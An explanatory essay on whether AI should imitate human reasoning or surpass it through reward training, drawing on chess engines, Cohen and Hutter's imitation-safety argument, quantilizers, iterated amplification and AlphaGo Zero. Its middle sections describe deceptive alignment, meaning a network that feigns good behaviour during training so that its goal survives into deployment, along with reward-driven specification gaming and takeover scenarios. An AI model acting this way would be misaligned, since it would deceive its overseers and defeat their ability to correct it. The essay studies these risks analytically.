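# Should AI be trained to think as humans do or to exceed human reasoning? The positions, the evidence and the consequences for safety

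## What it means for a machine to think as people do

Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two main ways. In imitation learning, a system learns to predict or reproduce what people wrote or did, which ties it to human examples, including their faults. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and training makes behaviour that earned reward more likely. This can take the system past the best human performance, and can also lead it to methods that no person would recognise. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, go through both kinds of training. Researchers disagree about how much of each is safe as these systems become more capable, because the mix affects how well people can understand, check and correct what the systems do.

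The choice between modelling AI on human thought and using some other standard is much older than language models. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig classified definitions of AI by whether they concern thought or outward behaviour, and by whether they require likeness to people or rationality, which loosely means doing the right thing. "Thinking humanly" means reaching conclusions by the process that people use, so it depends on psychology. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted more than correct solutions from their General Problem Solver, built around 1960, so they compared the order and timing of its steps with those of human subjects. "Thinking rationally" means drawing conclusions that logic or probability supports, whether or not any person would reach them the same way.

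For most of AI's history, researchers aimed for machines that reason rationally rather than as people do, because mathematics defines good reasoning more precisely than psychology describes human reasoning. Language models brought back the human standard because people's written thoughts turned out to be extremely good training material.

### Four senses of "humanlike"

A system can resemble people in its answers, by giving the output a person would give; in its steps, by reaching the answer the way a person would; in its errors, by going wrong where people do; and in its aims, by behaving in ways that tend towards outcomes people pursue. Having an aim in this sense doesn't imply feelings or consciousness, and even a thermostat has one.

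Chess shows how far a machine can have one of these properties without the others, because some of them can be measured using millions of recorded games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) took positions from games between people on Lichess and measured how often different programs chose the move the human player had made. Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches possible continuations, matched the human move 33 to 41% of the time. Leela, an open-source version of the self-taught program AlphaZero, reached 46% at best. Maia, a network of the same general kind that learned from human games, reached almost 53%.

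Chess websites weaken Stockfish for amateurs by limiting how far ahead it searches, but the weakened engine does not make the mistakes an amateur would, even when it loses as often. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the strongest version of Stockfish predicted the moves of even fairly weak players better than the weakened versions did. Maia almost always predicted people's moves better than Leela did, including large blunders. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes the objective of Maia's successor, Maia-2, as matching human play at a given level of skill, mistakes included.

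Neither result shows whether a machine follows the same reasoning steps as people. Maia predicts a move from the board position without calculating ahead, and adding a search made its predictions worse. Human players calculate ahead at least some of the time. Maia therefore resembles people in its answers and errors, but the evidence leaves open whether its internal process resembles their thinking. A machine can also share people's aims without resembling them in other ways. Stockfish tries to win, as its human opponents do, but plays moves they would not.

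Language models make errors that few people with the same abilities would make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems as "jagged" because they can answer expert-level science questions but may fail to count the objects in a picture.

### Ability and manner

"Exceeding human reasoning" can mean reasoning better than people or reasoning unlike them. All four combinations of ability and manner are possible. A weakened Stockfish plays no better than an amateur, but it doesn't play like one. A Maia model trained on the games of middling players is no better than they are and plays much like them, at least in its moves. A full-strength engine is both better than people and different from them. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) call modern engines "decisively superhuman" in *Chessformer* and add that their behaviour remains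 opaque even to experts. The fourth combination, better than people but similar in manner, would be a reasoner that works through a problem as a careful person would, but a thousand times faster and without getting tired. No existing system clearly fits that description, though a language model that writes out its working in ordinary sentences comes close on the surface.

Like a chess engine, a pocket calculator beats people at its task by working nothing like a human mind. Nobody worries about the calculator, because its procedure is fixed, its designers understand it completely, and anyone can redo the sum on paper. So an unfamiliar method is a problem only when people can neither follow it nor easily test its result, which is roughly the situation of an amateur looking at an engine's quiet move in a complicated position.

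In chess, whether a system plays like a person seems to depend much more on its training target than on its type of network. Monroe and colleagues used one network design both to predict human moves and to play strongly. Trained on human games, it predicted 57.1% of human moves on a test where the original Maia predicted 51.6%. Trained on games that engines had played against themselves, it added more than 100 points to Leela's rating, and the resulting program beat Stockfish in tournaments. A major new release in the field rarely gains 50 points.

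### How developers make a language model

Training starts with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually complete record of how one group made its models, reports that the largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then on another 1.9 trillion of more carefully chosen material. Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge. But *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that a base model has learned to continue documents, not to follow instructions. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions.

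It is mostly fair to describe pretraining as imitation of people, but less so than it used to be. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data for *K2-Horizon* were synthetic, meaning that software generated or rewrote the text. A model that learns from such text imitates people indirectly.

Developers next fine-tune the model on examples. They collect requests paired with good responses and continue the same next-token training on them, which teaches the model to answer requests. This is still training by imitation, but on a smaller and better-chosen set of examples.

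Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's ratings instead of examples. People compare pairs of the model's responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a person would favour. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. People still set the standard, but the language model depends less on human writing because raters can prefer responses they could never have written themselves.

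The last method drops the rater too. Where a program can check the result, by comparing an answer with the known solution or by running code against tests, developers can use that check as the reward. This is called outcome reward, and it depends only on the final result. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

In practice, developers combine these methods and vary their order. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) follows the training of Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model, through pretraining, fine-tuning on worked reasoning, preference tuning without a separate reward model, and finally outcome reward. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five copies of its largest model as specialists in fields such as search and scientific reasoning, merged them into one model, and then did the final fine-tuning on demonstrations. *What Broke & Why*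 (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining.

### The two objectives

Underneath these stages lie two mathematical objectives. Pretraining and fine-tuning on examples both minimise a loss:

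L = − Σ log p(the human's next token | everything before it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token the human writer used, and the sum runs over every token in the training text. The term −log p is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the same objective with the sign reversed, as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise. Wang and colleagues show that lowering this loss amounts to reducing the distance between the model's distribution of text and the distribution in the data. A model that minimised the loss perfectly would therefore produce each continuation, right or wrong, exactly as often as the writers did.

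Reinforcement learning maximises an expected reward:

J = E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from the model's own responses to x

Here x is the problem, y a complete response, r the reward, and E the average over the responses that the model tends to give. With outcome reward, r is usually 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own text instead of a person's. The reward determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that text, whereas imitation counts every token in the data equally, regardless of its quality.

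Developers can also combine imitation with reward. RLHF typically trains a model to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of itself, usually the fine-tuned model. The penalty is a measure of that distance multiplied by a coefficient, β. A large β keeps the model close to what it learned by imitation, while a β of zero means that only the reward counts.

To illustrate the difference, suppose 100 people have written out solutions to 48 × 25. For brevity, this example treats each whole solution as a single step.

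| Written solution | People who wrote it | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| 48 × 20 = 960; 48 × 5 = 240; total 1,200 | 80 | 1 |
| 48 ÷ 4 = 12; 12 × 100 = 1,200 | 10 | 1 |
| 48 × 20 = 960; 48 × 5 = 200; total 1,160 | 10 | 0 |

A perfect imitator gives these solutions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its average loss, in natural logarithms, is 0.64, the lowest that any model can achieve on this data, and it gets the right answer 90% of the time. A second model divides by four in 90% of its attempts and uses each of the other solutions in 5%, so it is right 95% of the time. Its average loss is higher, at 2.71, because it gives a probability of only 5% to the method that most people used. Training by imitation penalises this model for being unusual and does not reward it for being right more often. A model that never made the slip in the bottom row would have an infinite loss, because it would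 give that solution a probability of zero.

Outcome reward reverses the ranking, 0.95 against 0.90. It also rewards the two correct methods equally, so it doesn't push the model towards the one that people find natural. A solution that ran "48 × 20 = 950; 48 × 5 = 250; total 1,200" would earn full reward too, because its two mistakes cancel. Process supervision, which applies reward or correction to the steps as well as the result, would catch the mistakes, but someone has to decide what a good step looks like.

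Trial and error is also limited because, as *What Broke & Why* points out, it cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. A model that never tries dividing by four, for example, won't find out that it works. How much this matters depends on how widely a system explores. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and no human games.

### Chain of thought

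Modern language models usually answer a hard question by first writing a chain of thought, in which they break the problem up, try an approach, and sometimes notice a mistake and go back. The model predicts each new token from the text so far, including what it has just written, so the chain of thought serves as a scratchpad. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) cites a formal result that models of the standard design can solve strictly more kinds of problem with such intermediate steps than without them. In practice, the gains have been largest on complex tasks in mathematics, software and science.

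Language models learn to write out their reasoning from human text. Their pretraining data contains many explanations of how people worked something out, and fine-tuning often adds more examples. Outcome reward, which is given for correct final answers, then affects the written reasoning only indirectly. It makes whatever the model wrote before a correct answer more likely, whether or not people can read it. Developers can also use outcome reward without first fine-tuning on worked examples, as they did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

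Kempt and Lavie argue that the useful question about models that write out their reasoning is now whether that reasoning is "human-level" rather than "human-like". They regard it as real reasoning, learned by imitating people who think aloud, but more brittle than human reasoning because it lacks common sense and contact with the physical world. Their argument is philosophical and does not rest on measurements of what happens inside a model. The internal calculations that produce the written reasoning are not guaranteed to follow the same steps.

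### Why safety depends on the choice

People can most easily check reasoning they could have produced themselves. A reviewer can find the faulty step in an argument they understand, but when a correct-looking answer comes from an unfamiliar method, they have to test it independently or trust it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg warned that algorithms which approach problems very differently from people may be "uninterpretable, hard to learn from, or even dangerous for humans to follow". Aims are also easier to judge in a machine that thinks as people do, because people guess at one another's intentions by asking what they would want in the other's place, which works only to the extent that the two are alike. Familiarity is no guarantee, since people deceive each other and a faithful imitator would have learned to do so too, but an overseer at least knows what human deception looks like.

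There are four positions on this problem. Supporters of imitation would keep training close to what people wrote and did, so that systems inherit human methods and limits. Supporters of learning from experience would let systems discover what works by acting and observing the results, because, they argue, human data cannot contain what no human has yet found out. Others accept superhuman ability if the system keeps reasoning in text that people can read. A fourth group would build a superhuman predictor, a system that forecasts and explains better than any person but pursues no goals of its own.

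## The case for training systems to imitate people

Supporters of imitation worry that training on reward also strengthens tricks the designers didn't intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reward-based training in reasoning made such tricks 32% to 170% more common in four pairs of open models. Imitation instead trains a system to match human behaviour, and Cohen and Hutter (2025) base a safety argument on that difference in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They claim only that a very capable system that learned to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction, not that it would be harmless.

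### The argument from likeness

The argument has four premises.

1. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, to the point of leaving everyone else defenceless.
2. If someone did gain it, very few people in that position would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any person, and easy to tell apart from one.
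4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.

"Advanced" here means accurate. A more advanced imitator predicts people better, and need not outperform the people it copies.

Premise 1 is true but supports less than it seems to, because nobody has ever been in a position to take over the world. Some people conquered as much of it as they could. An imitator that did get the opportunity would be in a situation with no human examples, so the argument would then depend on premise 2. That premise is plausible, because extinction would destroy nearly everything that nearly anyone cares about, and even a tyrant would lose his subjects. But it allows for a few exceptions, and a company that ran an imitator of many different people billions of times might produce some of them. Limited ability is probably the better protection, because a system no more capable than a person is unlikely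 to get the opportunity unless developers run it very fast or in enormous numbers.

The argument depends most on premise 4. Training lowers the average error, and a system could predict people very well on average while going badly wrong in one situation in a billion. Cohen and Hutter respond that the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts catastrophe. They argue that training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from a person, which is a safe target, so critics should explain how training would miss it and make every step of the explanation plausible. That is a fair demand in a debate about what is likely, but someone deciding whether to release a system would want evidence that training had hit the target.

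The argument also doesn't cover today's chatbots. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as reward-trained systems that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model. Only the base model is an imitator in the relevant sense. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict systems that plan far ahead and are trained to be as competent as possible, and to exempt imitators from those rules.

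### Planners inside the imitator

Cohen and Hutter examine six explanations of how a system trained to imitate people might become dangerous. In most of them, part of the network pursues its own goal and comes to control the whole system's behavior.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that because people plan, a system that learns to predict their decisions will presumably learn something like their planning, though not an exact copy. A person may plan only so far ahead, or care about a goal only up to a point, and the system might infer a planner without that limit. Gathering power may be useful to such a planner whatever its goal is.

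Cohen and Hutter put this in terms of simplicity. Learning systems tend to favour short descriptions that fit their data, and "do X as well as possible" is often shorter than "do X as a person would". If some human examples happen to look optimal, the system might learn the shorter rule, and the optimal way to do almost anything could begin with taking control of all available resources.

They reply that a rule has to fit all the data, and people get bored, make slips and stop when a result is good enough. A system that planned optimally in a few contexts and like a person everywhere else would need a longer description than one that planned like a person throughout. Human examples also don't look optimal in the sense that the objection requires. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper hasn't first taken over the world to make sure the wording comes out right. Cohen and Hutter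 also consider near misses, where the dangerous rule is only a small edit away from the correct one. Training selects rules by how well they predict, so it will probably find any small edit that improves the predictions.

This defeats the simplicity version, but it is a weaker reply to Krueger's own example. A planner with no time limit and a planner that looks fifty years ahead might choose the same action in nearly every situation the data cover. If the unlimited planner were good enough to find a route to power, it would often behave unlike a person, and training would correct it. A mediocre one might find no such route until it had more resources or more time to compute, so the difference might not appear until after training. Krueger was unsure how much the problem matters. He allowed that small mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless, and that developers could keep planners out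 by restricting what the system can learn.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan, and that the planner may discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine takes in a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and then returns a plan. If the plan is to manufacture computers by sending emails and drawing on a bank account, no computers get made until something sends the emails. The one exception they allow is a routine whose available actions are to write values into the computer's own memory, because returning the plan would also carry it out. But predicting what people do never requires a plan of that kind.

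Cohen and Hutter make the stronger case here, although their point about execution is weaker than it looks. Developers now connect language models to email, browsers and payment systems, so other software carries out much of what the models write. The other half of their reply is that an imitator writes the kind of plan a person would make, decent and a bit lazy, without the ruthless thoroughness of an optimal one. This protects people even when software carries out the plan, but only as long as the imitation is good, so the dispute returns to premise 4.

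In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more troubling possibility, which they called deceptive alignment. Suppose the network contains a planner that has some goal and knows it is inside a network in training. The planner would then do best to imitate well throughout training, so that training doesn't change its parameters (the internal numbers that make it up), and to pursue its own goal after release. Such a network's training record could look the same as an ordinary imitator's. Hubinger and colleagues said only that this might happen, and Cohen and Hutter note that the paper's examples concern reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter address the imitation version because many people believe the argument covers that too.

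They doubt that the planner would have the model of the world that the scenario requires. A planner emerges inside an imitator only if it improves predictions, and for that it needs to track only what happens inside the network until the network outputs its prediction. Training does not reward it for representing a world that continues after the next parameter update.

Cohen and Hutter also doubt that a planner inside a network trained to imitate people could protect itself. The network must contain a part that predicts what a person would do. During training, the planner is useful only for passing that prediction on, and, as Cohen and Hutter put it, "A rock could do that." Its parameters could be put to better use, for instance in spotting exceptions, so training would tend to dismantle it. The planner has no way to stop this, because it can only pass the prediction on or interfere with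 it, which gives it no fine control over how a huge number of parameters change.

The reply makes deception look unlikely in a pure imitator without ruling it out. Cohen and Hutter say that the argument isn't conclusive, and they trust it less than arguments that don't depend on the network's design. For example, the case for the planner's gradual removal gets more complicated if the planner and the imitating part share parameters. Their doubt about the planner's model of the world can also be challenged, because the web contains plenty of text about how developers train language models, and an imitator of that text has to represent those facts somewhere. They would presumably answer that knowing how training works is different from connecting it to the effects of one's own outputs, and that the connection adds complexity without improving predictions. Researchers would need experiments to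 find out whether the connection forms anyway. Once developers add training on reward, the comparison with a rock no longer holds, because planning can then increase the reward.

The remaining three objections rest on stranger assumptions. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that accurate prediction requires decisions about what to attend to, and that the part making them would seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have learned only what its choices do inside the computation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested in 2016 that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that distant intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and will insert a well-timed false item. Cohen and Hutter reply that the same explanation without the beings is simpler. In 2022, the essayist Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that continues its own text as the story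 of an AI taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter point out that human authors can't write takeover plans that work outside the story.

### Handing back uncertain choices

The argument so far assumes that the imitation is good, but an imitator that is still learning makes mistakes. One mistake can lead it into situations that its human examples never covered, where it is likely to make more. Ross and Bagnell derived a bound on an imitator's errors that grows with the square of the number of steps. Theorists usually limit the problem by assuming that the environment restarts, for example that a self-driving system gets a new car after every crash. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops that assumption. Its imitator never restarts and never stops learning, and it asks the human demonstrator to choose when it is uncertain.

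The imitator keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each candidate gives a probability to every possible action, and its weight depends on how well it has predicted the demonstrator's choices so far.

1. The imitator ranks the candidates by weight and keeps the leading ones. A candidate stays if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
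2. For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose the demonstrator is an insurance clerk who approves or refuses claims, and two candidate models of the clerk remain. One gives approval a probability of 80% and refusal 20%, and the other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator uses the lowest figure for each action, so it approves 60% of the time, refuses 20% of the time and asks the clerk in the remaining 20% of cases. If a third remaining candidate gave approval only 10%, the imitator would approve 10% of the time, refuse 20% of the time and ask the clerk in the other 70% of cases. It never takes an action by itself if any leading candidate gives that action a probability of zero.

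Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and a client quits once the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it referred an average of about 487 requests per run to the agent, and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation in three steps out of eight, so the agent handled only about 4% of requests. After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading candidates gave a particular recommendation probabilities ranging from 11% to 44%, and the imitator cautiously used the lowest.

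The theorems extend this to any environment and to any demonstrator who is on the list of candidates. If w is the initial weight of the true model, that model stays among the leading candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If θ is the probability of asking for help at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite, so requests get rarer, although they may never stop. An event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided that the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it. This last result is the attractive one for safety, because nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance or say how bad they are.

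The guarantee is numerically very weak. As an event becomes rarer under the demonstrator, the bound on its probability under the imitator shrinks only about as fast as a power of a logarithm. In a generous case with two possible actions, an initial weight of one half on the true model, an α of 0.05 and 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 100% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about 1 in 10^4,284. Even then, there is a chance of up to 10% that the true model drops out of the leading candidates, in which case the bound doesn't apply. The theorem shows that this kind of caution works in principle, and the simulated travel agency suggests that it can work far better than the proof guarantees.

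The proofs also require one of the candidates to match the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often infeasible, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person somewhere. They think a close match would plausibly be safe too, but don't prove it. The danger is that all the leading candidates could be wrong in the same way. The imitator asks for help when they disagree, so in that case it would act without asking.

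### Choosing among the better human actions

Even if it worked perfectly, this imitator would only be as good as the person it copied. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a quantilizer that would do somewhat better, with a known amount of added risk. It starts from the actions a person might take and the probability of each. It ranks them by how well they achieve the goal, discards everything below the top fraction q, and picks at random from the rest in the same proportions as a person would. When q is 1, this is plain imitation. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer comes to pick the highest-scoring action that a person might conceivably take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes such a system as a compromise between a human and a maximiser, which always takes the highest-scoring action available.

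The safety guarantee takes one line. If p(a) is the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer does, then

Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q

because discarding the lower-ranked actions can multiply the probability of any remaining one by at most 1/q. Multiplying both sides by the harm that each action does, and adding up over all actions, gives an expected harm of at most 1/q times the human level. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful.

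Suppose that one human action in a million ends in disaster, and that a quantilizer ranks a million actions by score, one of them disastrous. With q set to 0.01, it keeps the top 1%, or 10,000 actions, and picks one of those at random. If the disastrous action is among them, perhaps because it exploits a flaw in the score, the risk is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the human rate. Otherwise the risk is zero. A maximiser would be certain to cause the disaster if the disastrous action scored highest. Lowering q to 0.0001 raises the limit on the quantilizer's risk to 1 in 100, and at a q of one in a million the limit reaches 100% and no longer guarantees any safety.

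That calculation is for a single choice. Over 1,000 separate choices, a risk of 1 in 10,000 each time adds up to nearly 10%, compared with 0.1% for the person. If a disaster requires a particular combination of choices, the factor of 100 applies to each of them, so a two-step disaster could become 10,000 times as likely as it is with a person, and a three-step disaster a million times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Choosing a whole plan at once would keep the factor at 100, but someone would then have to supply a realistic distribution of complete human plans and a way to score them.

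Another, subtler problem is that the guarantee counts only harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proved that quantilization gives the best guaranteed performance when the score can underrate an action only by a limited amount. If the score can miss unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. Ordinary human actions may do hidden good that makes up for their hidden harm, and a quantilizer might keep the harm while discarding the good.

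Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to stay up and move forward. In all three tasks, reinforcement learning exploited the faults in the score, and the quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted. The quantilizers did clearly better than plain imitation only at hopping, and only with q at 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at pinball, even though pinball was the one task where the theory offered a guarantee. Each setting had five training runs, so the results are modest evidence that quantilizing is better than maximising a faulty score, and hardly any evidence that it is better than imitating people.

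Developers can get close to a quantilizer by drawing 100 answers from an imitator and keeping the one that scores highest. A disastrous answer can win only if it is among the 100, so its chance is again at most 100 times its chance in a single draw. This method takes a lot of computation when q is very small, and a discussion in the newsletter of the research group Forethought treats how to train a quantilizer as an open problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds the problem of where a trusted distribution of actions would come from. It also compares choosing the risk level to turning a knob that seems to improve performance while the risk rises until the system fails, possibly without warning. A developer under competitive pressure would be tempted to keep raising the risk level.

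### Getting past human ability

A quantilizer still can't do anything that no person would do. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post about the same theorems, argues that projects that imitate human reasoning are similarly limited and can basically deliver faster thinking, not better thinking. Critics also doubt that an imitator could keep learning indefinitely. Christiano rejects the idea that imitation caps a system's abilities. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he argues that the person giving the demonstrations can use AI systems too, so a system that imitates the person and their AI assistants could perform far beyond any unaided human.

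*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned that idea into a training method called iterated amplification. In the version based on imitation, developers first train a system to imitate a person. They then give the person many copies of the system, and the person answers harder questions by dividing them among the copies. Developers train a second system to imitate the answers that the person and copies produce together, give the person copies of that system, and repeat. Beth Barnes described the ideal behind the method on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the answer a person would give if they could put sub-questions to copies of themselves, who could do the same with further copies, and so on.

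One round might begin with the question "Can the supplier raise its price without the buyer's agreement?", asked about a 300-page contract. Suppose the first system imitates a lawyer who has time to study five pages properly.

1. The lawyer divides the contract into 60 parts and gives one to each of 60 copies, with the instruction to list every clause about prices or changes to the terms.
2. The copies return 14 clauses. Clause 41 ties the price to an index, and clause 88 allows the supplier to choose the index.
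3. The lawyer gives both clauses to another copy and asks whether they let the supplier raise the price alone. The copy answers that they do.
4. The lawyer answers the original question: yes, under clauses 41 and 88.
5. Developers put the contract, the question and the answer into the training data, along with thousands of similar cases, and the second system learns to give such answers directly.

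If this works, the second system handles 300 pages as well as the first handled five. In the next round the lawyer could ask about 60 whole contracts, or 18,000 pages. The system's ability would then be well past the human level, but the lawyer would still have chosen how to divide the question and combine the answers. The second system may reason quite differently from the team, though, because it learned from the team's answers and not from the steps that led to them.

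Even rare errors can spoil this. If each of the 60 copies gets its part right 99% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all 60 are right only 55% of the time. Nearly half of the answers in the training data would then rest on at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes wouldn't matter, but the second system would learn to reproduce those that did. Giving each part to three copies and taking a majority vote would raise the 55% to 98%. But copies of one system are likely to make the same mistakes, and a vote can't catch a mistake that all three share.

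Some questions are also hard to divide. A definition on page 12 may change the meaning of a clause on page 240, and a copy that sees only one of the pages can't detect this, so the lawyer has to know enough to ask about the connection. The second system might also learn a shortcut, for instance that large suppliers usually reserve the right to raise prices. This shortcut would fit most of the training answers but fail on an unusual contract, and in the next round 60 copies would apply it.

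The safety argument gets weaker with each round of training. Cohen and Hutter's premises are about people, and nobody has observed what a person does with thousands of tireless assistants who have assistants of their own. If the first system is a safe imitation and the lawyer combines the answers sensibly, the team may well be safe. But the second system then has to imitate the team faithfully, and the same must hold in each later round. An occasional bad answer that does little damage when a single imitator gives it could enter the training data for its successors.

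When Christiano and Amodei introduced the method on OpenAI's website, they described their work on it as preliminary. Christiano's main worry about imitation was that copying a person is often harder than achieving the goal by other means. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* he imagines a video game where the human player sometimes collects a star that the system can't learn to reach. If training rewards play that passes for human, and collecting stars is the clearest sign of a human player, the system may chase stars and finish with very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score in some other way. He suggests that the person stop collecting stars, so that the system can copy how they play. This is extra work for the demonstrator, and developers who care only about the score can avoid it by training on the score directly.

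## The case for learning beyond human data

Training on the score directly has a long record of success in AI, and some of the people behind that success want to take the approach much further. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more and more computation beat methods that relied on human knowledge.

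Sutton's explanation is that computing gets much cheaper over a decade or two but hardly at all during one research project, so a researcher who wants a quick improvement builds in what people already know about the problem. He says this always helps at first, but the gains later level off and a rival method that relies on computation overtakes it. He thinks two kinds of method can keep using extra computation indefinitely: search, which tries out possible courses of action, and learning.

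Many chess researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some complained that this wasn't how people played. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes with neural networks.

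Sutton's examples are good evidence against hand-built human reasoning but weak evidence against imitation. He criticizes building in "how we think we think", which is different from learning from human examples. He credits the later progress in speech recognition partly to huge training sets, and recordings of speech come from people. Language models also fit his lesson, because developers supply text and computation and don't write down rules of grammar or reasoning. A system that did better without any human examples would be stronger evidence against imitation, and the best-known one plays Go.

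### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned without human games. It started with the rules, the scoring system and the layout and symmetry of the board, and learned everything else by self-play.

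Its neural network looks at a position and produces two outputs, a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the winner between −1 and +1. The network's internal numbers start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. They improve through a repeated cycle:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the average for every move that led there.
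2. The program plays a move with a probability that depends on how many simulations tried it. After the first 30 moves of a game, it always plays the one that the most simulations tried.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its forecasts come closer to the actual results.
5. From time to time, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. The winner guides the search in the next 25,000 games.

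Within a simulation, the search always follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, and U is a bonus for moves that the network likes or that the search has neglected:

U = c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and there are only two moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 90% and 10%. After 100 tries, the search has followed the first move 90 times, with an average evaluation of 0.1, and the second 10 times, with an average of 0.3. Adding the bonuses of about 0.10 and 0.09 gives totals of 0.20 and 0.39, so the next simulation follows the second move. If that move keeps leading to good positions, it might end up with 1,200 of the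 1,600 simulations. Training would then move the network's probability for it from 10% towards 75%.

This works because a search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network trains on moves somewhat better than its own. As the network improves, so does the search. The program also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search may try any move and training has a chance to reinforce it.

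The formula for the training loss shows how close this is to imitation. Leaving out a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large, the loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the actual result, v is the forecast, π(a) is the search's probability for move a, and p(a) is the network's. The second part is the imitation loss used in pretraining, with the program's own search in place of a human writer. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis say that this frees the program from the limits of human knowledge.

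### What the matches show

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. It won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had learned from human games before it began self-play.

| Program | Started from human games? | Rating | Best-known result against people |
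|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 | Beat the European champion in 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 | None |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 | None |

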